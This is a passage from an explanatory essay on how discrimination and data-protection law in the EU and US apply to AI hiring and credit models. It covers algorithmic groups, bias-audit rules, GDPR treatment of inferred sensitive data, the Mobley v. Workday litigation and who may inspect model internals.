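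The Dutch student grant algorithm flagged students with a migration background more often. One of its inputs was distance from the parental home, which is neither a place of birth nor a particular neighbourhood. Checking the algorithm's inputs against the EU lists would have turned up only age, and the directive that lists age covers only work.

### Groups that nobody has named

A claim of indirect discrimination requires a group that someone can describe and compare with others. The worst-treated cluster of Dutch students could be described by age, education and distance. But a neural network can sort people by mouse movements, by pixels, or by hundreds of weak features that nobody can summarise. Wachter calls the resulting groups incomprehensible. She also considers groups that people understand but the law doesn't list, such as dog owners, video gamers and single parents, and calls both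 kinds algorithmic groups. She assumes that neither kind correlates with protected groups, since the existing rules on proxies would otherwise apply. Single parents are a poor example, because most are women.

Wachter first asks whether existing doctrine can protect algorithmic groups. Lawyers justify protecting a group on the grounds that its members can't change the trait, the trait is irrelevant to the decision, the group has suffered oppression, or society recognises it as a group. She finds that algorithmic groups usually fail these tests. Discrimination is also usually wrong partly because the decision-maker regards the group as inferior, and a model's rejection of dog owners involves no such belief.

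She then argues that discrimination law protects people's access to jobs, credit, housing and education so that they can plan their lives, and that a model blocks the same access when it refuses loans because of scrolling speed. Applicants can't plan around this criterion if they don't know about it, can't tell what counts as good scrolling, or can't control how they scroll. The criterion may also change when the lender retrains the model. In practice, applicants can't leave the group, just as they can't change their age. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and attributes it to opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntary or invisible data, and the lack of any social concept for the group.

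A feature inventory could solve only part of this problem. If an auditor finds a feature and correctly labels it "slow scrolling", people can understand what defines the group, but no law lists it. Wachter argues that transparency alone is not enough, because a candidate who learns that interview software tracks eye movements still can't control them. She proposes a "right to reasonable inferences". Before using such a criterion, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the method is accurate.

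Joshua Brand and Mélanie Gornet, researchers at Télécom Paris, were largely sympathetic after hearing Wachter present the paper. Brand points out that a bank could refuse a loan because of the applicant's browser and explain this accurately, without giving a valid reason for the refusal. Gornet adds that a company can equalise results between groups by treating everyone badly, so individuals need legal rights of their own.

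The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan's view of the law's purpose leads to a different conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, discrimination law exists to reduce gaps in advantage between social groups. People who scroll slowly may lose at one bank and gain at another, so there may be no lasting gap to reduce. That would change if most lenders bought the same model, because the same people would then lose at most of them. There is currently little evidence that any algorithmic group is worse off across society.

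Lack of control is also a very broad test, since it applies to talent as well as to eye movements. Wachter accepts this and leaves the justification for each criterion to be judged in context, so her theory identifies criteria that need justifying but not which of them should be illegal. She also makes the stronger claim that AI makes good decision criteria practically impossible, but a lender can freeze a simple model, publish its inputs and explain how an applicant could improve their score.

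A general right to equal treatment would avoid having to decide which groups to list, but Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that it could burden courts with trivial cases. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) proposes rules for each sector instead. A legislature could then, for instance, ban the use of scrolling speed in credit scoring but allow it in fraud detection.

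### What mandatory audits have to test

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets the details. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires selection rates for the sex and race or ethnicity categories that employers report to the federal government, and DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* adds combinations of the two. An audit must therefore report on Black women separately, even though the EU Court refused to recognise a combined ground in Parris. For each category $g$ with selection rate $s_g$, the auditor reports the impact ratio:

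$$\text{IR}_g = \frac{s_g}{\max_k s_k}$$

The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so a small group can be left out of the comparison even when its attribute is on the list.

The city's human rights law covers far more attributes, including disability, religion, caregiver status and, since 2023, weight. A New Yorker in Kaltoft's position could sue an employer for weight discrimination, but nobody has to check whether a hiring tool penalises heavier applicants.

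The required audit can also miss a penalty on parents that falls mainly on women. Suppose a tool selects 25 percent of applicants who mention parental leave and 50 percent of everyone else. If 10 percent of women and 2 percent of men mention leave, the tool selects 47.5 percent of women and 49.5 percent of men, and the impact ratio for women is 0.96. Under federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so 0.96 looks reassuring even though mentioning leave halves an applicant's chance of selection.

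California and Illinois regulate automated hiring without requiring a bias audit. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing list of protected grounds to automated systems. That list includes marital status and "medical condition", which the statute defines narrowly as health problems related to cancer and certain genetic characteristics. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups and from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. Its list of protected grounds has included family responsibilities since 2025, so Illinois employers have more reason than most to test for discrimination over parental leave.

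Colorado's 2024 AI Act listed limited proficiency in English in its definition of algorithmic discrimination. This attribute had a large effect in the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues. The act never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 and the governor signed a replacement in May. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the new law drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the required impact assessments and risk management programmes.

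The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public services. It requires companies to give notices, keep records and, where commercially reasonable, provide human review of adverse decisions. It has no list of protected attributes and no bias test, though companies remain liable under existing state discrimination law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The law mentions English proficiency only in requiring companies to make their notices accessible to people with limited English.

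## What an internal finding proves in law, and what it obliges a company to do

Suppose an auditor finds a feature for illness in a hiring model, in a country that bans discrimination based on health. The feature alone usually doesn't break discrimination law, because that law regulates how companies treat people. Whether it breaks data protection law is less certain, because that law also regulates what companies do with information before they make any decision.

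### Three findings and two kinds of discrimination

Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the United States, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact there, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others.

| What the auditor has shown | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination |
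|---|---|---|
| The model represents the attribute | No, because nobody has been treated differently | No, because there is no outcome to compare |
| The attribute changes decisions | Strong evidence if the law lists the attribute; American courts may also ask about intent | Only if a listed group loses out and the company can't justify it |
| It changes decisions only when a researcher amplifies it | No, because no real applicant gets the amplified decision | No, though it may be a warning |

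Title VII forbids American employers to treat people worse "because of" a listed attribute. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court described the test for this as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Comparing a matched pair does the same, so its result is closer to legal proof than a feature or a probe score.

American law also requires intent for disparate treatment, and it is unclear how this applies to a neural network. In Johnson Controls (1991), the Supreme Court held that an openly discriminatory policy is unlawful even if the employer means well. In Feeney (1979), it held that a law neutral on its face is intentionally discriminatory only if legislators acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A model that infers religion from a letter and lowers the score fits neither case neatly. If ablating a religion feature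 restored the score, a claimant could argue that the model works like a written rule against that religion. The employer would reply that it never chose the feature. EU law largely avoids this dispute because it does not require intent for direct discrimination.

In the mortgage study, researchers produced the third finding in the table by steering Gemma far beyond the natural difference between names. The study also found 22 pairs in which the name alone changed the decision. Those pairs could cause a lender more legal trouble than the steering result, even though approval rates were equal overall. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court refused to let an employer excuse a discriminatory test by pointing to a balanced final result. But a claimant would still have to show that the model responded to race and not to some quirk of a particular name.

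In a few areas, the law restricts obtaining information as well as using it. The ADA bars American employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, and GINA bars them from requesting or buying genetic information. An employer whose interview chatbot asks about an applicant's health could break the ADA rule even if the answers never affect the score. The employer probably doesn't break it if a model only registers what the applicant chose to write.

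The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) summarises Title VII's three-step test for disparate impact. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

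Ablation could help with the first and third steps. If a model ranks candidates just as well without a feature for employment gaps, and the edited version rejects fewer women, that version could be the alternative the third step requires. Claimants can bring a case without such evidence, because Title VII lets them treat a whole decision process as one practice if they can't separate its elements. The UK Supreme Court went further in Essop (2017), where nobody knew why older and ethnic minority candidates did worse on a civil service test. It held that claimants don't have to explain why. Better interpretability tools could make it harder for American claimants to prove their cases if courts began to expect them to separate a model's elements.

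### Wrong guesses, and guesses about someone else

A model may infer an illness that the applicant doesn't have. The ADA's "regarded as" rule, which protects people from rejection for a supposed impairment, can cover such mistakes. Suppose a model treats a year's gap in employment as a sign of cancer, when the applicant spent the year sailing. The applicant could have a claim, but would have to show that the model rejected them because it treated the gap as a sign of illness and not as missing experience. A good test would be to compare matched pairs of applications that give different explanations for the same gap. An illness feature that activates on the unexplained gap would add some support.

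Courts would also have to accept that an employer "regards" someone as ill when only its software has made the inference. The rule also doesn't cover every health prediction. In Shell v. BNSF (2019), a railway refused to hire an obese man because it feared he would develop conditions such as sleep apnoea and diabetes. A federal appeals court held that the rule covers impairments an employer thinks a person has now, but not ones it expects them to develop later. The rule might therefore not cover a model that predicts future illness.

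The shopkeeper in CHEZ, the Bulgarian case about electricity meters, could claim ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. The EU Court told the national court to consider any evidence that the company had acted on ethnic stereotypes, including its assertion that mainly Roma people tampered with meters. By the same reasoning, a white graduate of a historically Black college could have a claim if a model treated the college as a sign of race and marked the graduate down. Such a claimant would need evidence like Karvonen and Marks' test, in which editing the race direction reduced the effect of the college.

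### Federal enforcement in the United States

The disparate-impact provisions of Title VII remain in force, but federal agencies have largely stopped using the theory. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to "deprioritize" such cases, as The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a campaign group, recounts. The changes since then differ by sector:

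- **Employment.** In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations. An Amazon driver challenged the closure of hers, but a court dismissed the case for lack of standing, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.
- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in a rule that Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes. The bureau published it in April 2026, to take effect after 90 days.
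- **Housing and mortgages.** The housing department proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact rules in January 2026. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, and an agency can't overrule that.
- **Federally funded programmes.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules in December 2025. The health department followed on 24 July 2026, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.

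In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. The office said that a disparity matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, and that an employer can justify almost any rational practice. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and state law, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

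The records used to compare groups may also disappear. In July the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), which contain the 0.8 threshold for impact ratios.

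This makes evidence that a model uses a trait more valuable relative to evidence that outcomes differ between groups. The Office of Legal Counsel wants claimants to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and to identify an equally effective alternative. Matched pairs and ablation could help claimants do both, whereas a gap in selection rates doesn't establish either.

### Mobley v. Workday

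The most important American case testing these rules on hiring software is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and received no offers. He sued Workday itself in 2023. In July 2024, the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

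In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed one plaintiff to add a claim against Workday that comes close to the subject of unlisted attributes. She did not decide whether the allegations were true. The plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that Workday's software screens people out by "inferred health status", using signs such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

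Finding a feature for medical leave in Workday's software wouldn't refute the company's statement, and finding none wouldn't prove it, because the model could penalise employment gaps without representing health.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the case data contained no ages.

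Even a listed attribute can therefore be missing from the records. Submitting matched résumés with different graduation dates could test the software for age bias without anyone's real age, but it couldn't show which applicants the software scored. Workday adds that plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the challenged features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence for the company, since most job applications end that way. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027.

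### When an inference becomes sensitive data

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, applies to almost any automated operation on personal data, including running an applicant's letter through a model. It is harder to say whether Article 9 also applies. That article forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or union membership, and data on health or sex life, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It does not list age, marital status or region.

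The EU Court has extended Article 9 to inferences in three rulings:

- **C-184/20 (2022).** Lithuania published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. The Court held that Article 9 covers such names because readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from them.
- **C-252/21 (2023).** Meta collected data on its users' visits to other websites and apps. If such a visit reveals sensitive information, Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted it.
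- **C-21/23 (2024).** Customers bought non-prescription medicines from a German pharmacy through Amazon. Their orders were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 addresses whether a trained model still contains personal data about the people in its training set. The Board concluded that this depends on the model. A developer can call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those people's data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant. The Board expressly left Article 9 out of its analysis. The opinion therefore doesn't settle the status of activations that a model computes for a new applicant and discards a moment later.

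There is a good argument that Article 9 covers a model's activations. If a probe can read an applicant's religion from them, they reveal it by deduction, much as the partners' names did in the Lithuanian case. After the Meta ruling, a company can't defend itself by saying that the inference was wrong or unintended. And an applicant whom the model rejects because of religion suffers the harm that Article 9 is meant to prevent, even if no person sees the inference.

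But Glocker's group could predict race from an untrained network with random weights. If a network counted as processing any attribute a probe could detect, nearly every network would process every sensitive attribute that could be predicted from its inputs, and Article 9 would cover most automated processing of text and images. The activations may also reveal nothing that the input doesn't. A letter that mentions the applicant's mosque already reveals the applicant's religion. And in the three rulings, a person could infer the sensitive information directly from the data, without training a classifier.

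The Court doesn't appear to have ruled on activations. It could reasonably distinguish between a model that only carries information forward from the letter and one that infers an attribute and uses it to assess the applicant. The second is much closer to a human reviewer who guesses a candidate's religion and acts on the guess. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, companies also may not base decisions made solely by software on Article 9 data without explicit consent or a specific law in the public interest.

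Once an auditor applies a probe and saves a religion score for each applicant, those scores are almost certainly sensitive data about identifiable people, even if a score is wrong. The audit therefore needs its own legal basis.

### Permission to look for bias

The EU's AI Act provides such a basis. Article 4a, added by amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, allows companies to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes most software for hiring and credit scoring. The amendments extend it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

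The conditions are strict. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists several:

- The processing must be strictly necessary.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company must limit reuse of the data and keep them secure.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

The second condition matters most for a search that starts from features. Matched pairs can consist entirely of invented applications, so a company that only wants to test whether a model penalises a religion will rarely need real applicants' data. A company searching for unlisted attributes has a better case for using real letters, because invented ones contain only what their author thought of. The auditor could record which features fire on real letters, delete the individual scores and run the tests on invented letters. But to measure whether real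 Muslim applicants fare worse overall, the company would need to know or estimate which applicants are Muslim.

The permission is available now, but providers of high-risk systems don't yet have to examine their data for bias. For hiring, credit and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, that duty starts on 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Existing discrimination and data protection law already applies.

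### What a company has to do after a finding

Finding that a model represents an attribute creates no general duty to change the model. A European company may still have to update its data protection impact assessment, since the finding can change the risk to applicants. If matched pairs then confirm an unlawful penalty, the company will continue to discriminate if it keeps using the model. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider will have to correct or withdraw a system that doesn't comply with the Act. It will also have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

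American employers are more restricted in how they can fix a model. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden them to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, sex, religion or national origin, so a developer who finds that one group scores lower can't lower that group's cut-off. Karvonen and Marks' method is easier to defend because it applies the same edit to every candidate, although computing the edit requires data on race.

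Timing also matters. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable. The Court also said that employers may consider fairness to all groups when designing a test, which favours fixing a model before using it. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts accepted this, removing a race direction to close a gap would be risky, but removing it because the model treats individuals differently by race would be easier to defend.

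### Does looking create evidence against the company?

A company might prefer not to look for suspicious features, since a list of them could help someone sue it. The plaintiffs in the Workday case asked for the company's bias tests, and a judge denied the request in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the results to a regulator. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, the privilege also covered the testing code, and Workday had limited access to people who needed the tests for legal advice.

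Maatman and colleagues advise companies to organise their bias tests in this way. This reduces the risk of testing but makes the results less useful, because the engineers who could fix a model may not see them and outside researchers can't check them. A feature inventory that an interpretability team compiles during ordinary product development would probably not be privileged, because its purpose is not legal advice. Privilege also doesn't protect the underlying facts, so plaintiffs who get access to the model can run their own tests.

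Disparate impact doesn't require knowledge, so a company can be liable for a penalty its model applies even if it never looked for one. But knowledge can make a violation more expensive. Under the federal age discrimination law, workers can recover double back pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded the possibility.

Some rules reward testing. Under California's 2025 regulations, courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how broad and recent the tests were, and how the employer responded. An employer that relies on its tests in court will probably have to disclose them and give up the privilege. Since 1996, federal law has protected the results of lenders' voluntary fair-lending tests, on the condition that the lender corrects any likely violations. The credit rules protect a test only if it produces information that isn't available from loan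 files. Matched pairs of invented applications would probably qualify, but a search for features in real applicants' letters might not.

### Who may inspect the model

Few legal powers mention a model's internals explicitly, and most were written with documents, datasets or source code in mind.

| Who | What they can demand | Would it include activations? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authorities | Personal data, other information they need, and access to processing equipment | Probably, when the system processes personal data |
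| EU market surveillance authorities | Documentation and datasets for high-risk systems, and source code as a last resort | Unclear |
| Notified bodies, which certify some high-risk systems | The trained model and its parameters, as a last resort | Yes, since they could run the model and record them |
| The EU's AI Office | Access to general-purpose models for evaluation, through an interface or other technical means | Possibly |
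| Parties to an American lawsuit | Electronic records in the other side's control, to inspect or test | Possibly, on terms set by the court |

The clearest power rarely applies to the decisions in these audits, because providers of hiring and credit systems normally certify their own compliance without a notified body. Different companies may also hold the applications and the model. In the Workday case, the judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. An employer that uses a commercial language model through an interface holds the applications but can't see the model's activations. An investigator may need orders against both the employer and the model's provider to run the model on real applications and record its activations.

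Applicants have weaker rights of access. In Meister (2012), the EU Court held that a rejected applicant can't demand the employer's file on the person it hired, but that courts may count a complete refusal to disclose information as one sign of discrimination. In 2025, the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must submit them to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see. The ruling doesn't entitle applicants to the algorithm itself, so they are unlikely to receive a list of features. But a company that doesn't know which attributes its model uses will find it hard to give an accurate explanation.
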